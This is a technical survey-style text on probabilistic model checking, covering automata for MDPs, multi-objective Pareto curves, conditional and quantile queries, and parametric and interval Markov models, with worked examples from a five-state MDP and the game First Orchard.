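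The survey *Word Automata with Limited Nondeterminism* (Li, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small automaton that reads sequences of 0s and 1s and branches at the first letter. One branch accepts if infinitely many 0s follow, the other if infinitely many 1s follow. Every sequence satisfies at least one condition, so the automaton accepts them all, and the correct probability is 1 in every model.

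Suppose a Markov chain outputs a 0 and then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to output only 0s or only 1s from then on. In the product, the policy has to pick the automaton's branch before the coin toss, so the highest probability it can achieve is 0.5. An unsuitable automaton can only make the computed maximum too low, because an accepting run exists only for sequences that satisfy the formula. If the formula describes a failure, this error makes the system look safer than it is.

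An automaton is good for MDPs if the product gives the correct maximum probability for every finite MDP. In the product, the policy picks the automaton's next state together with the action. The branching automaton becomes good for MDPs if it may also stay in its initial state for any number of steps. The policy can then wait until the run has settled in an end component and pick the branch that matches the letters that recur there.

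A limit-deterministic automaton is deterministic after its first accepting transition. Not every such automaton is good for MDPs (the failing automaton above is a counterexample), but the standard translations from LTL produce ones that are. Tools rely on these translations because deciding whether an arbitrary Büchi automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard.

For some formulas, the reduction in states is large. Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues give an example in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, where the goal is that, infinitely often, $a$ holds and $b$ holds exactly $n$ steps later. A deterministic automaton has to track which of the last $n$ steps had an $a$, which takes about $2^n$ states. Their automaton instead picks a single $a$, counts $n$ steps, checks for $b$ and starts again. A wrong pick does no lasting harm because the automaton can always try again.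 For $n = 10$, this automaton has 11 states, while translating the formula with the LTL library Owl and then applying their general reduction method gives 1,024.

The general method works for all LTL formulas, but the size of the reduction varies. It reduced Owl's automaton for a requirement on a retransmission protocol from 261 states to 21, but reduced an automaton for nested "until" operators only from 433 to 249.

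### Markov chains are easier

Checking an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete for Markov chains and, according to *Are Good-for-Games Automata Good for Probabilistic Model Checking?*, 2EXPTIME-complete for Markov decision processes. Given a suitable automaton, the rest of the check takes polynomial time in both cases, so the difference in complexity comes from the size of the automaton.

Unambiguous automata are suitable for Markov chains. They may have many runs on a sequence, but at most one is accepting. The algorithm only adds up probabilities, so it does not have to find this run in advance, and uniqueness ensures that it counts no sequence twice. Li and colleagues illustrate the reduction in states with the language of sequences that contain exactly one $ sign and have a 1 exactly $n$ positions before it. An unambiguous automaton needs $n+2$ states for this language, while a deterministic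 one needs at least $2^n$. LTL formulas translate into unambiguous automata with only a single exponential increase in size.

The product with an unambiguous automaton is no longer a Markov chain, and its equations need an extra condition. Take a fair coin and an automaton with two states, $p$ for sequences that begin with heads and $q$ for those that begin with tails. After reading a toss, the automaton may move to either state, but only one of them fits the next toss. If every infinite run is accepting, the probabilities of acceptance satisfy

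$$x_p = \tfrac12(x_p + x_q), \qquad x_q = \tfrac12(x_p + x_q).$$

Any two equal numbers solve these equations. Every sequence begins with either heads or tails, so we can add $x_p + x_q = 1$, which gives the correct value of 1/2 for both. *Markov Chains and Unambiguous Automata* (2016) shows how to find such conditions in general and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

Li, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Markov Chain Model Checking*, shrink the automaton before they build the product. They use good-for-games automata, in which a rule based only on the letters read so far can make every choice correctly, whatever comes next. An automaton that is both good for games and unambiguous is essentially deterministic, so requiring both properties at once would gain nothing. The method uses them one after the other:

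1. Add the choice of next state to each letter, which makes the unambiguous automaton deterministic over a larger alphabet.
2. Reverse the acceptance condition, so that a run is accepting if the marked transitions occur only finitely often.
3. Apply a polynomial-time algorithm by Abu Radi and Kupferman, which finds the smallest good-for-games automaton of this type.
4. Restore the original condition and settle the remaining choices by fair random draws.

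The random draws preserve correctness because all next states for the same letter accept the same sequences, and choices occur only at marked transitions. If some run on a sequence eventually stops taking marked transitions, a random run reaches, with probability 1, a part of the automaton where it stops taking them too. Otherwise, every run takes marked transitions infinitely often. The resulting automaton therefore accepts each sequence with probability 0 or 1, and the probability computed from the product is correct.

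The method reduced 255 states to 10 on a family of automata designed to show the effect, and it reduced the product with a 20-state Markov chain from 3,200 states to 200. The gain was smaller on benchmarks from earlier work, where automata shrank by a factor of two to three. The implementation extends PRISM.

*Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (Baier, Klüppelholz and Spork, June 2026) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for another compact format. This format uses several small automata for finite words to describe a requirement through the sequences that end in a repeating cycle. These families of automata can be exponentially smaller than deterministic Rabin automata, but translating LTL into the deterministic version still takes doubly exponential space in the worst case. A version with unambiguous components avoids this blowup,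 but the polynomial-time algorithm handles it only if the leading automaton, which tracks the sequence from the start, is deterministic.

### Goals that must hold surely

A policy meets a goal surely if every path that can occur under the policy satisfies the goal, and almost surely if it meets the goal with probability 1. The robot's alternating policy succeeds surely, while the coin-tossing policy succeeds only almost surely. If action right sometimes fails and leaves the robot in C, no policy can succeed surely, because the action could fail on every attempt, but repeating right until it works still succeeds almost surely.

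To check a sure goal, a tool treats chance as an opponent who can pick any outcome of positive probability. The exact probabilities therefore do not matter, and a sure guarantee holds even if the modeller estimated them badly, as long as the model includes every possible outcome.

*Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) combines the two kinds of goal. The aim is to maximise the probability of one goal among the controllers that surely satisfy a hard requirement. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a controller can repeatedly try an operation that succeeds with probability 1/2, but the hard requirement permits only finitely many tries. A controller that gives up after $N$ failures succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, which is about 0.999 for ten tries. This probability can be made arbitrarily close to 1, but no controller that meets the hard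 requirement attains 1. To attain it, a controller would have to continue after every failure, which would violate the requirement on the path where all tries fail, even though that path has probability zero.

If the limit on tries only had to hold almost surely, the controller could keep trying until it succeeded, which would require no memory and succeed with probability 1. So when a constraint must hold surely, there may be no optimal policy, whereas for an LTL goal alone an optimal policy with finite memory always exists.

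Restricting the search to finite-memory policies can also change the result. Yamauchi and Tei cite an MDP in which every finite-memory policy that surely meets the hard goal has probability 0 of meeting the second goal, while a policy with infinite memory has probability 1.

Their own results concern finite controllers in stochastic games, where an opponent makes some of the choices. Both goals are lists of conditions of the form "if $E$ recurs forever, so does $F$". Deciding whether a controller can meet a given target probability is coNP-complete. Deciding whether any controller attains the best value is complete for $\mathrm{P}^{\mathrm{NP}}$, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time given a solver for NP problems. MDPs are the special case without an opponent, so these problems may be easier for them.

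An optimal finite controller, where one exists, can also be very large. In the worst case, its number of modes grows in proportion to the product of the denominators of the model's probabilities, even if the number of states stays fixed. For an LTL goal without a sure constraint, an optimal controller never needs more modes than the automaton has states, whatever the probabilities are.

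## Several objectives at once

A controller usually has to meet several requirements, such as finishing its task reliably and finishing it quickly. A different policy may be best for each. In the five-state example, one policy reaches Goal with probability 1 and another ends the run after two steps, but no policy does both.

### Achievable points and the Pareto curve

A point $(p, c)$ is achievable if a single policy reaches Goal with probability at least $p$ and takes at most $c$ steps on average to enter Goal or Fail. The Pareto curve consists of the achievable points at which neither value can improve without making the other worse.

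Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, define three kinds of query:

- An achievability query asks whether a given point is achievable. In the example, (0.7, 6) is not.
- A numerical query asks for the best value of one objective under bounds on the others. The lowest expected number of steps with a success probability of at least 0.7 is 6.6.
- A Pareto query asks for the whole curve.

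Three of the four memoryless deterministic policies in the example give the corners of the curve, and under the fourth the run never ends. Always playing b gives (0.5, 2), playing t in I and b in B gives (0.9, 11.2), and always playing t gives (1, 14).

The curve consists of the two line segments that join these corners. Each additional percentage point of success requires 0.23 more steps on the first segment and 0.28 more on the second.

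Points between the corners require randomisation. Suppose the controller tosses a fair coin before the run and then follows either the policy for (0.5, 2) or the one for (0.9, 11.2). The controller's success probability is 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9, and its expected number of steps is 6.6, the average of 2 and 11.2. Mixing policies in this way always averages their values, so the set of achievable points is convex in every MDP.

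Without the coin, the fastest memoryless policy with a success probability of at least 0.7 takes 11.2 steps. A deterministic policy with memory can do much better. If it plays t on its first seven visits to I and b from then on, and always plays b in B, it succeeds with probability 0.709 in 6.80 steps. Playing t on only the first six visits lowers the probability to 0.687, and no deterministic policy reaches 0.7 in 6.6 steps. Storm can restrict a multi-objective analysis to non-randomised policies with limited memory, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), a report on a tool competition.

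Numerical queries are also useful when the environment makes the choices. Forejt and colleagues give the example of finding the maximum probability of a system-wide error, assuming that one component fails with probability at most 0.02. The maximum is over all environments that satisfy this assumption.

### A linear program over expected visits

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, reduce achievability to a linear program. Its variables describe what a policy does: $y_{s,a}$ is the expected number of times the run takes action $a$ in state $s$. The literature calls these numbers an occupation measure. In every state that is not a target, the expected number of departures must equal the expected number of arrivals, counting the start of the run as one arrival in the initial state. For the example, this gives

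$$\begin{aligned}
y_{I,t} + y_{I,b} &= 1 + 0.9\,y_{I,t} + y_{B,t},\\
y_{T,t} &= 0.1\,y_{I,t},\\
y_{B,t} + y_{B,b} &= y_{I,b} + 0.2\,y_{T,t}.
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of reaching Goal is $0.8\,y_{T,t} + 0.5\,y_{B,b}$, and the expected number of steps is the sum of all five variables. Both are linear, so one linear program can bound the first and minimise the second. With a bound of 0.7, the solution is $y_{I,t} = 5$, $y_{I,b} = 0.5$, $y_{T,t} = 0.5$, $y_{B,t} = 0$ and $y_{B,b} = 0.6$, which gives an expected 6.6 steps.

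Dividing each variable by the total for its state gives a policy. In I, the policy plays t with probability 5/5.5 = 10/11 and b with probability 1/11, choosing again at random on every visit. In B, it always plays b. This policy needs no memory and achieves the same point as the coin toss before the run.

Expected visits can be infinite, for example under a policy that alternates between I and B forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore first remove the states from which no target is reachable. They then show that they need only consider policies that have a positive probability of reaching some target from every remaining state. If such a policy is memoryless, all the expected visits are finite. Their paper covers only probabilities, and a 2011 paper by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and others added expected rewards.

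### Closing in on the curve with weighted sums

Forejt and colleagues replaced the linear program with a series of single-objective problems. In the example, we can add a penalty of $\lambda$ steps for entering Fail and minimise the expected total cost, $c + \lambda(1-p)$, by value iteration or policy iteration. The optimal policy gives a point on the boundary of the achievable set, and the minimum is a lower bound on $c + \lambda(1-p)$ for every policy.

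The calculation first optimizes each objective on its own. This gives two policies, whose success probabilities and expected numbers of steps are (0.5, 2) and (1, 14). Mixing them achieves a success probability of 0.7 in 6.8 expected steps. So far, the only lower bound on the expected number of steps is 2, the minimum for any policy.

The next penalty is $\lambda = 24$, which makes the two known points equally good, with $c + \lambda(1-p) = 14$ at both. Minimising this sum finds a better policy, (0.9, 11.2), for which the sum is 13.6. Mixing this policy with (0.5, 2) lowers the number of steps for $p = 0.7$ to 6.6. Every policy satisfies $c + 24(1-p) \ge 13.6$, so a policy with $p = 0.7$ needs at least 6.4 steps.

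A penalty of 23 makes (0.5, 2) and (0.9, 11.2) equally good. Minimising with this penalty finds no better point and raises the lower bound to 6.6, which is enough to answer the query. A Pareto query continues in the same way on the other segment and stops when the two approximations are close enough everywhere.

When every objective is a reachability probability, each weighted sum is also a reachability probability in a slightly modified model, as *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) explains. This model adds a new target and a new sink, and the weights determine the probability of moving from each old target to the new one.

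The bounds are only as reliable as the single-objective solutions used to compute them. Forejt and colleagues used value iteration with the usual threshold of 10⁻⁶, so their method is subject to the errors that this stopping rule allows.

### Memory, model size and the number of objectives

If every target is absorbing, memoryless randomised policies suffice for every achievable combination of reachability probabilities. If a run can visit more than one target, the policy may need memory of which ones the run has already visited. Adding this memory to the state can multiply the number of states by up to $2^n$ for $n$ targets. LTL objectives also require taking the product of the MDP with an automaton for each formula.

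Some goals need both memory and randomisation. Suppose a robot in room 1 can stay there or move permanently to room 2, and we want a positive probability of each outcome. A deterministic policy always leads to the same room. A memoryless policy that leaves with positive probability on each step will eventually leave with probability 1. The robot can achieve both outcomes with positive probability by tossing a coin once and remembering the result. Etessami and colleagues use an example of this kind.

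They also prove that, for a fixed set of objectives, checking achievability takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. If the objectives are LTL formulas, the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the size of the query, as it is for a single formula.

Computing the exact curve can take much longer. Even with two reachability objectives, some MDPs with $n$ states have curves with $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners, which grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. An approximation avoids this problem by using a smaller set of achievable points. For every achievable point, some point in this set is at least as good in every objective after its values are multiplied by $1+\varepsilon$. For a fixed number of objectives, an algorithm can find such a set in time polynomial in the model size and $1/\varepsilon$.

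In the experiments by Forejt and colleagues, curves for two objectives took between 2 and 11 optimisations. For a team-formation protocol with 907,993 states, adding a third objective raised the number of optimisations from 6 to 57 and the time from 13 to 142 seconds.

### Approximating the curve by simulation

In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2026) simulate many randomly chosen policies without building the state space, and estimate all the objectives from the same runs.

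The simulator represents each policy as a 32-bit number. In a state with several actions, it hashes this number together with the state and uses the result to pick an action. The same number and state always give the same action, so the simulator follows a deterministic policy without storing a table of actions. For each objective, an additional bit records whether the run has reached that objective's target.

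The runs give a confidence interval for each objective, and these intervals form a box around the policy's estimated point. The method adjusts the confidence levels so that, with probability at least 90% in the experiments, all the boxes contain the true values at once. From each box, it then takes the corner with the worst value for every objective, and it forms all mixtures of these corners. With the same confidence, all the resulting points are achievable.

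The most optimistic corners do not bound what other policies can achieve, because the sample may have missed the best policies. D'Argenio and colleagues prove that a version that samples forever converges to valid bounds on both sides, but only if it eventually tries every deterministic policy of the required kind. A 32-bit number can distinguish about 4.3 billion policies, far fewer than First Orchard has. After any finite time, the method therefore guarantees that certain trade-offs are possible but cannot rule out better ones.

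For practical use, the paper proposes three algorithms with a fixed number of simulation runs. They first discard policies that look poor, then evaluate the remaining ones with new runs. Reusing the old runs would favour policies that had merely been lucky. The experiments covered 40 benchmark instances and sampled fewer than 10,000 policies in each run. Accuracy is measured below by the factor by which the computed points must improve to cover the true curve, so 1 is perfect:

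| Model | Objectives | States | Exhaustive model checking | Simulation | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, depth 7 | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s to 8.4 min | 1.00 to 1.42 |
| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 26.1 million | over 1 hour | 2.5 to 28 s | 1.71 to 3.08 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 10.7 million | 15 min | 5.6 to 13 s | 7.30 to 18.7 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8 to 28 s | 43.5 to 117 |

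Storm could not handle six objectives even on a model with 317 states, while simulation came close to the true curve. On the scheduling model, however, 15 minutes of exhaustive model checking gave a far better answer than a few seconds of simulation. The approximation factor was infinite on several grid worlds because the true minimum of an objective was 0 and no computed point attained it. Changing the random seed could change the curve considerably. Sampling many policies with few runs each usually worked better than evaluating fewer policies precisely.

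The method applies only to models in which a run ends with probability 1 under every policy. D'Argenio and colleagues note that existing exhaustive tools give inconsistent results for multi-objective queries on other models.

### What expected values hide

Two policies can have the same success probability and expected cost but behave very differently. In the five-state example, tossing a coin before the run and choosing randomly on every visit to I both give a success probability of 0.7 and an expected cost of 6.6. However, 54% of runs end within two steps with the coin toss, compared with only 16% with the repeated choice.

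A reward-bounded probability, the chance of reaching the target within a given budget, shows this difference. As with step bounds, the best policy may need to track the remaining budget. Volk and colleagues compute the maximum probability of winning First Orchard within $k$ rounds for every $k$ up to 40.

One can also fix the required probability and compute the smallest budget that achieves it, which is called a quantile. In the five-state example, the maximum probability of reaching Goal is 0.576 within four steps and 0.608 within five, so the smallest budget for a probability of at least 0.6 is five steps. Storm also supports quantiles with several budgets, such as time and energy.

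A conditional probability is the probability of a goal among only the runs in which some event occurs. It equals the probability that both the goal and the event occur, divided by the probability of the event. In First Orchard, the maximum probability of winning is 0.6314, but it falls to 0.3198 given that the raven comes within one step of the orchard at some point. The players win every game in which the raven never gets that close. Under the policy that is best overall, the raven therefore gets that close in at most 54% of games, because the players lose at least 68% of those games but only 37% of all games.

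The policy affects the probability of both the goal and the condition, so a policy that maximises the unconditional probability of the goal may not maximise its probability given the condition. When the goal and the condition are both reachability properties, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the maximum conditional probability.

Conditional expected rewards are harder. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal*, give an example in which a run enters one of two branches with probability 1/2 each. The first branch leads to the goal with a reward of 1. In the second, the policy can either go straight to the goal with no further reward, or gamble. Each gamble earns 1, after which the policy chooses again with probability 1/2 and otherwise the run fails. The task is to maximise the expected reward among the runs that reach the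 goal.

Never gambling gives 0.5. Always gambling gives 1, because every run in the second branch eventually fails and is excluded from the average. The best policy gambles three times and then goes to the goal, which gives 11/9 ≈ 1.22. If the first branch gives a reward of $r$ instead of 1, the best number of gambles is $r+2$. The policy must therefore count its gambles, and its choices in one branch depend on the reward in the other, which it can no longer reach. Deciding whether the maximum exceeds a given threshold is PSPACE-hard.

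## Transition probabilities that are not known exactly

Every calculation so far has used exact transition probabilities, such as the 0.8 for moving from T to Goal in the five-state example. But an engineer may know only that this probability is between 0.7 and 0.9. We can replace 0.8 with an unknown $p$, so that T leads to Goal with probability $p$ and to B with probability $1-p$, and see how the results depend on $p$.

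The policy that plays t in I and b in B reaches Goal with probability $p + (1-p)/2 = (1+p)/2$. An error of 0.01 in $p$ changes this result by only 0.005.

The maximum over all policies, by contrast, depends only on whether $p$ is positive. If $p$ is positive, a run that always plays t keeps returning to T until it succeeds, so the maximum is 1 whether $p$ is 0.8 or 0.001. If $p = 0$, the top route never succeeds, and the best choice is b in B, which gives 0.5. For this maximum, ruling out $p = 0$ therefore matters more than measuring $p$ accurately. The size of $p$ still affects how long success takes. Always playing t takes $12/p - 1$ steps on average, which is 14 for $p = 0.8$ and 11,999 for $p = 0.001$.

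### Shared and independent unknowns

In a parametric Markov model, the transition probabilities are expressions over parameters, such as $x$ or $1-x$, and the same parameter can appear in many transitions. If a network contains ten relays of the same type, one parameter can stand for the loss rate of all ten. Choosing a value for every parameter gives an ordinary Markov chain or MDP.

An interval MDP instead gives a range for each transition probability. The probabilities can take any values in these ranges that sum to 1 for each action. Interval MDPs belong to the larger class of robust MDPs, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) survey in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set of all the transition functions considered possible. The policy has to do well against an opponent, usually called nature, that picks the worst transition function in this set.

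Most algorithms for robust MDPs assume that the uncertainty in different parts of the model is independent, a property called rectangularity. An uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular if the transition probabilities for one action in one state never restrict those for any other state-action pair. Interval MDPs have this property. A set is $s$-rectangular if the transition probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but those in different states may not. The uncertainty set for the ten relays with a common loss rate satisfies neither definition.

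Rectangularity lets an algorithm find the worst probabilities for each state separately. Suilen and colleagues list how hard it is to compute the worst-case discounted reward of a given policy, and which policies are sufficient for an optimal result. For convex uncertainty sets, which contain every mixture of their members, the results are:

| Independence | Complexity | Sufficient policies |
|---|---|---|
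| $(s,a)$-rectangular | polynomial | memoryless, deterministic |
| $s$-rectangular | polynomial | memoryless, randomised |
| none | NP-hard | with memory, randomised |

For non-convex sets, the problem is NP-hard in all three cases.

An example from the survey shows why $s$-rectangular models can require randomisation. Action a earns 50 with probability $x$ and 100 otherwise, while b earns 100 with probability $x$ and 50 otherwise. Nature picks $x$ between 0.1 and 0.9 without seeing which action the policy takes. If the policy always plays a, nature picks 0.9 and the expected reward is 55. Always playing b also gives 55, because nature then picks 0.1. Tossing a fair coin between the two actions gives an expected reward of 75 for every $x$.

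Treating dependent transition probabilities as independent makes the results too pessimistic. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that flips a coin of unknown bias. In an interval model, the coin's bias could change with the contents of the agent's memory, which is unrealistic.

*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a run reaches the target only by taking three particular transitions in a row. Their probabilities are $p$, $1-p$ and $q$, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7. The product $p(1-p)q$ is at most 0.175, at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.7$. An interval model treats the first two steps as independent, so it allows $p = 0.6$ in the first and $p = 0.3$ in the second, which raises the maximum to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294.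 If the target is a failure and its probability must not exceed 0.2, the system meets the requirement, but the interval model's bound is too high to prove it.

### State elimination

For a parametric Markov chain, a tool can compute the reachability probability as a formula in the parameters. One method is state elimination, which removes states one at a time and redirects the transitions around them. For example, suppose a controller in the five-state example always plays t in I, and in B plays t with probability $y$ and b with probability $1-y$. The induced chain has parameters $p$ and $y$.

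1. State I leads to itself with probability 0.9 and to T with probability 0.1. A run cannot stay in I forever with positive probability, so we can delete the loop and divide the other probability by 1 − 0.9. State I now leads to T with probability 1.
2. State B leads to I with probability $y$ and to Goal and Fail with probability $(1-y)/2$ each. To remove B, we multiply these by $1-p$, the probability of moving from T to B, and attach the results directly to T. State T now leads to I with probability $(1-p)y$ and to Goal with probability $p + (1-p)(1-y)/2$.
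3. We remove T in the same way, so that I takes over its transitions. This gives I a new loop with probability $(1-p)y$.
4. We delete this loop and divide by $1-(1-p)y$. The probability of reaching Goal from I is

$$f(p,y) = \frac{2p + (1-p)(1-y)}{2\,\bigl(1-(1-p)\,y\bigr)}.$$

For $y = 0$, the formula gives $(1+p)/2$, as before. For $y = 1$ and any positive $p$, it gives 1. For $y = 1$ and $p = 0$, the numerator and denominator are both 0, because the run can never leave the loop that step 4 deletes. Many methods therefore require the parameter values to be graph-preserving, which means that the same transitions exist at all of these values.

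The parameter $y$ in this example is part of the policy. Parameters can also represent policies for partially observable MDPs. In these MDPs, a policy cannot distinguish certain states and must use the same probabilities in all of them, so the states share a parameter. Jansen, Junges and Katoen explain in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) that finding a policy with a given amount of memory for such an MDP is equivalent to finding suitable parameter values in a Markov chain.

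### Why the formula grows so large

Once a tool has the formula, it can insert thousands of parameter values without checking the model again. Unfortunately, the formula can be enormous. Jansen and colleagues describe a chain with $n$ parameters and $n+2$ states, in which a run reaches the target only if it survives $n$ steps. The probability is

$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_n).$$

This product has $2^n$ terms when multiplied out, which is more than a billion for $n = 30$. The factored form is short in this case, but no known method keeps the formula small for every model. Computing the formula takes time exponential in the number of parameters, but polynomial in the number of states if the number of parameters is fixed.

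Intermediate results can also grow faster than necessary. Each elimination step multiplies and divides polynomials, and ordinary Gaussian elimination can double their degree each time. Cancelling common factors slows this growth, but finding those factors takes a lot of computation. *Parametric Markov Chains* (Hutschenreiter, Baier and Klein, 2017) improved on existing implementations by using fraction-free Gaussian elimination, an older method that avoids fractions during the calculation. The order in which states are removed also affects the growth, and tools choose it by heuristics.

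The size of the formula does not depend only on the number of states. A tool computed a formula of 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds for an electronic circuit model with about 300,000 states, but Volk and colleagues report that the formula for the winning probability in First Orchard is already very large for the 90-state version of the game.

### One good value or a whole region

In a parametric model, a designer who can set the parameters, such as the bias of a randomised protocol, needs to find only one combination of values that meets the requirement. If the parameters are unknown failure rates, the requirement must hold for every value in a region, such as all rates between 0.01 and 0.03.

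Proposed parameter values are easy to check, because inserting them gives an ordinary model, but finding good ones is difficult. Jansen and colleagues report that sampling methods can handle models with millions of states but become inefficient beyond about ten parameters. Methods that improve an initial guess by mathematical optimisation can handle thousands of parameters. Good values may still exist even if such a search finds none.

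Checking finitely many values cannot prove that a whole region is safe, because the region contains infinitely many. Junges and colleagues proved that finding one value that satisfies the requirement is ∃R-complete when the requirement is a bound with ≤ or ≥. The class ∃R lies between NP and PSPACE and contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Proving a whole region safe is co-∃R-complete, because a region is safe exactly when it contains no value that violates the requirement.

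The problem is this hard even for chains without cycles whose only parametric probabilities are $x$ and $1-x$. With a fixed number of parameters, finding parameter values takes polynomial time for Markov chains and is in NP for MDPs. For interval Markov chains, where no unknown is shared, verification takes polynomial time regardless of the number of intervals.

### Parameter lifting

Parameter lifting proves regions safe without computing the formula. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) introduced the method, which turns a question about a parametric chain into ordinary model checking of an MDP:

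1. Give each state its own copy of every parameter, so that no two states share an unknown.
2. Replace each copy with a choice between the lowest and the highest value in the region.
3. Compute the maximum probability of failure in the resulting MDP. If it is within the limit, the whole region is safe.
4. Otherwise, test individual parameter values for a violation. If none turns up, split the region and repeat the procedure on each piece.

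If the transition probabilities rise or fall steadily with the parameter, the choice in step 2 needs only two options, because the reachability probability is highest at one end of a copy's range. The MDP includes impossible combinations, such as a high value of $p$ in one state and a low value in another, so its maximum can be too high but never too low. Splitting the region reduces the error, because the copies can then differ by less.

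In the example by Heck and colleagues with a limit of 0.2, the first check gives 0.294, which is inconclusive, so we split the range of $p$ at 0.4. The piece from 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, so it is safe. The one from 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.252 and needs further splitting. Cutting it at 0.47 and 0.53 produces three pieces with maxima of about 0.197 each, which proves the whole region safe after six checks.

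Splitting takes much more computation when there are many parameters, because halving the range of each of $n$ parameters creates $2^n$ pieces. Jansen and colleagues recommend the method for up to about 15 parameters, or for models in which sharing has little effect. For a parametric MDP, the lifted model is a stochastic game, because one player can make the original choices while an opponent chooses the parameter values.

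*Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) explains that Storm's implementation first classifies a region with fast numerical methods, then confirms the classification by policy iteration with exact fractions. This avoids numerical errors that could make an unsafe region look safe.

The same procedure can divide a parameter space into safe and unsafe regions. An undecided strip usually remains along the border between them, so a common aim is to classify at least 95% of the space. The best method depends on the model. On a self-stabilising protocol with one parameter, lifting classified 64% of the space within milliseconds but only another 2% in the following hour, while a solver for polynomial constraints classified at least 99% of it within 15 seconds. On a circuit model with two parameters, lifting performed better than the solver.

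Heck and colleagues extended parameter lifting by replacing the intermediate MDP with an interval Markov chain, which allows transition probabilities to be arbitrary polynomials and lets their values reach zero. On models that the older method could also handle, the new one took 1.46 times as long on average.

Second, they merge consecutive steps that use the same parameter. In their three-step example, the first two steps become a single transition with probability $p(1-p)$, which lies between 0.21 and 0.25. The maximum is then 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, so one check replaces six. On one benchmark with 100 parameters, the method with merging needed a single region and at most two seconds. Without merging, it exceeded the one-hour limit on the same benchmark with only five parameters.

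Parameters restricted to 0 and 1 can also represent design decisions. Heck and colleagues checked a power-management system with 16 such decisions and two continuous parameters. Their method proved the requirement for all 65,536 designs in 0.62 seconds, while checking them one by one took 698.51 seconds.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an interval MDP, each state's value depends on both the best action and the worst distribution for that action. The robust Bellman equation for maximum reachability is

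$$x_s = \max_a\ \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,x_{s'},$$

where $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions that the ranges allow for action $a$ in state $s$. As before, target states have value 1. The equation is valid because rectangularity lets nature minimise separately for every state and action. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the cooperative value, which assumes that the uncertainty always works in the policy's favour.

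Value iteration and policy iteration both extend to this equation. However, Suilen and colleagues note that the natural counterpart of the linear program is not even convex. Each round of value iteration must also find the worst distribution, which takes only a sort:

1. Give each successor state its lower bound.
2. Sort the successors from the lowest current value to the highest.
3. Distribute the remaining probability in this order, raising each successor to its upper bound before going on to the next.

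Suppose that in First Orchard one apple is left, the raven is one step away, and each face of the die has a probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6. The six lower bounds add up to 30/36, which leaves 6/36 to distribute. The raven face has the lowest value because it loses the game. The three faces whose trees are already empty come next, and the apple and basket faces have the highest value because they win.

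The raven and two of the empty trees therefore receive 7/36 each, and the other three faces keep 5/36. The winning probability $w$ satisfies

$$w = \tfrac{10}{36} + \tfrac{19}{36}\,w,$$

so $w = 10/17 \approx 0.588$. With a fair die, it is 2/3.

For the full game, Volk and colleagues computed a robust winning probability of 0.4315 and a cooperative one of 0.7961, compared with 0.6314 for a fair die. They point out that this change to the die affects the result much more than the players' strategy does.

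Some of this range comes from the independence assumption, because an interval MDP lets the die's bias change with the position of the game. The worst die rarely shows an apple when only apples are left, and rarely shows a cherry when only cherries are left. No single die can be the worst in all such positions, since giving the basket and all four fruits 5/36 each would leave 11/36 for the raven, which is more than its interval allows. The players' guarantee against one die with a fixed but unknown bias is therefore better than 0.4315. Modelling such a die requires parameters shared by all positions.

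Ranges that include 0 need special treatment. Suppose $p$ in the five-state example may be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. Under the policy that always plays t, the robust equation for I reduces to

$$x = \min_{0\le p\le 0.8}\bigl(p + (1-p)\,x\bigr).$$

Every $x$ between 0 and 1 solves this equation, because nature can choose $p = 0$ and leave $x$ unchanged, but the correct worst-case value is 0. Many tools avoid the problem by requiring positive lower bounds for all possible transitions. Heck and colleagues instead collapse end components, as tools do for ordinary MDPs.

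### Uncertainty fixed once or chosen at each visit

The robust Bellman equation does not specify whether nature must use the same probabilities throughout a run. Under static uncertainty, nature chooses one distribution for each state and action and keeps it, which suits a component with a fixed but unknown failure rate. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature may choose again at every visit. This suits conditions that change, such as the weather.

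According to Volk and colleagues, the two interpretations give the same reachability probabilities and expected rewards in interval MDPs when there is no step limit. The worst distribution depends only on the values of the successor states, which are the same at every visit, so letting nature choose again at each visit does not change the result.

With a step limit, the results can differ because the worst distribution can change as the number of remaining steps falls. For example, a slow but reliable route is a good outcome early in a run but a bad one when too few steps remain to complete it.

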